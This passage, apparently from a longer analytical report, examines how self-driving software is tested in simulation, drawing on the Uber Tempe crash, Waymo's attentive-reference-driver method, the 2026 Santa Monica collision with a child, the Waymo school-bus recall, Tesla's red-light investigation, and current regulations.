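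Two of the other methods would have been harder to use on Uber's system. Erasing the pedestrian from the camera images would have left her in the lidar and radar data. Searching for states with a low expected return requires an agent that estimates that return, and the NTSB describes no such estimate in Uber's system. But a test with an unavoidable collision would have shown directly that the car did not brake to reduce harm.

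None of these tests covers the people and equipment around the software. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

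Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and brakes hard even when it can't avoid a crash. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this crash, so success in this case is weak evidence that the software would handle others. To test that, they would also have to vary her speed, her crossing angle and what she was pushing.

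### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

Waymo uses simulated conflicts to help decide whether its software is ready for the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tests in which another road user creates a danger and the car has to respond. Waymo compares the car's response with that of a simulated reference driver, whose reaction time, steering and braking come from data on human driving.

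*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains the method in more detail. Waymo takes its scenarios from data on human driving and crashes, from its own test driving, and from experts who know where the cars will operate. It runs them all in simulation, using sensor data from test tracks and public roads as well as artificial data.

The reference driver is called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is sober and already looking at the danger. Its response time depends on how quickly the conflict develops, which the model describes with a straight line:

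$$\text{response time} = a + b \times \text{ramp-up time}.$$

The ramp-up time is how long the conflict takes to become obvious. A car that drifts slowly into the lane has a longer ramp-up time than one that swerves into it, so NIEON takes longer to respond. Waymo changes $a$ to make the reference driver respond faster or slower, and chooses its value based on a minimum level of acceptable risk.

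The choice of reference driver can decide whether the software passes. Suppose someone steps out 11 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 8 metres per second and can brake at 8 m/s². A reference driver who responds in 0.75 seconds stops after 10 metres. One who takes a full second needs 12 metres and hits the person at 4 metres per second. Software that also hits the person at that speed does worse than the first driver but as well as the second.

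The pass criterion compares the software with NIEON on total collisions and, to account for severity, on collisions that cause injury. However, the software can do better overall and still crash in scenarios where NIEON would not. For example, if NIEON crashes in 30 of 200 scenarios and the software in 25, ten of those 25 could be crashes NIEON would have avoided. Waymo also builds the reference driver, selects the scenarios and runs the tests itself.

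A more fundamental limitation is that the test begins with another road user causing the conflict. It measures how well the car responds, but not whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly, a question that became important after a Waymo car hit a child. Waymo uses this test alongside others, so another part of its assessment may cover approach speed.

### The child in Santa Monica

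At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. She got out of the last one and quickly crossed between it and a large SUV in front. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

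After one of its cars hit a child near a Santa Monica elementary school, Waymo said the car had detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind an SUV and had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026).

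The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph approach speed but does not give an impact speed or mention the comparison with a human. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, does not mention the comparison in the document opening its investigation either. Peer review of the model would not confirm that Waymo entered the right distances and timings for this crash. Without an independent reconstruction, the 14 mph figure remains Waymo's own estimate.

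Even if the estimate is correct, it assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. The Waymo car's braking reduced the square of its speed by at least $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, which is more than $15^2 = 225$, so the same braking from 15 mph would have stopped the car before it reached her.

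The same calculation applies to the simulated human, whose braking reduced the square of the speed by $17^2 - 14^2 = 93$. Approaching at 11 mph, this driver would have hit the girl at about 5 mph. An attentive driver who slowed down beside a queue of cars outside a school could therefore have hit her at a lower speed than the Waymo car did, despite reacting later. These calculations assume the girl would have been in the same place.

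NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and whether it kept to the speed limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, because the limit next to the school is 15 mph. The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone, where the limit was 25 mph. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the zone, and the car could have reached 17 mph by accelerating gently after leaving it.

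In September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA began its investigation with a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and has not announced a finding.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

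NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, but some set off again too early. An existing feature was meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After this change, the software could classify a car as blocking the school bus and drive it on, out of the way.

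A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed this fault. The simulation has to continue until the bus switches off its lights and pulls in its stop arm. A counterfactual pair, with the stop arm out in one copy of the scene and retracted in the other, would show whether the signal keeps the car waiting. Waymo would also have to repeat the test with every release, because a change to the prediction software can alter how an older feature behaves.

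Waymo had installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, after what it called successful validation. It filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. But the incidents continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 illegal passes and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

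At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles. A simulation of the driving software alone would not have covered this failure, because the car relied on a person's answer. Waymo could test for it by including wrong answers from remote assistants in its simulations and checking whether the car continues against a signal it can still detect.

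In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its earlier investigation in favour of this one, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

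The fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and the new investigation began almost a year later, so there could be more incidents after the fix even if they had become much less frequent. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, but the "thousands" of weekly encounters it mentions are too vague to calculate a rate. The NTSB was also still investigating the Austin incidents in September 2026.

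### Tesla and red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and collided with other vehicles.

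At least some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light before driving into the junction. Such a car may have identified the light correctly at first and then reacted to something else, such as a green arrow for the next lane or a neighbouring car setting off. Engineers could test these explanations by keeping the car's own light red while changing the other lane's signal and the neighbouring car's movement independently, as in the four-condition test described earlier.

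Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. To check whether Tesla corrected the behaviour in general or only there, a tester would have to recreate the junction's layout of lanes and signals somewhere else.

In December 2025, after receiving 62 complaints and identifying 14 relevant crash reports, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a request for information. For each crash, the agency asked how the system had classified the traffic lights, whether that classification was correct and what the car planned to do. With those answers, it could distinguish failures to recognize a light from failures to respond to it. The agency also demanded the results of all related tests and simulations, including any that Tesla was still planning.

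The latest official update appears to be from March 2026, when NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to submit some of its answers because the company needed more time to compile information about its tests and software changes. The agency has not announced a finding. Electrek reports that, in the same month, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into nine incidents in poor visibility, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

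### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. They must be able to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car in plain view, although pedestrians are normally banned from such roads. An approved testing body checks collision avoidance on a track. Manufacturers may use simulation for situations that are hard to stage, if they can show the simulation is reliable. The regulation has no traffic-light test.

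The early 2026 draft of the UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer simulates the hazards the car may meet, including pedestrians and traffic lights if they occur where it will drive. Authorities then assess the evidence and the quality of the simulator, and have the car tested on tracks and roads.

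In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving cars. These should aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A careful driver is a more demanding comparison than the merely attentive simulated human in Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash. The Act does not list scenarios or specify who must simulate them. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in 2027.

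US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking includes track tests with pedestrian dummies. But no federal standard tests whether an automated car obeys traffic lights or requires simulated pedestrian scenarios. NHTSA recommends scenario tests like Waymo's and requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

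After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate the submissions. NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020, but the assessments were still voluntary in 2025. The NTSB also found that Arizona had not reviewed safety plans before allowing such tests, and recommended that it start.

California requires separate permits for testing and deployment. Under the deployment rules it adopted in 2018, manufacturers had to certify that they had tested their cars and were satisfied the cars were safe. The state let manufacturers choose the pedestrian and traffic-light scenarios.

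None of these rules explicitly requires a manufacturer to show why its agent passed. A safety case could include counterfactual pairs, but a manufacturer may also rely on collision rates, which do not show why the agent passed. NHTSA's request to Tesla comes closer because it covers what the software perceived and planned, but the agency sent it only after cars had run red lights on public roads.
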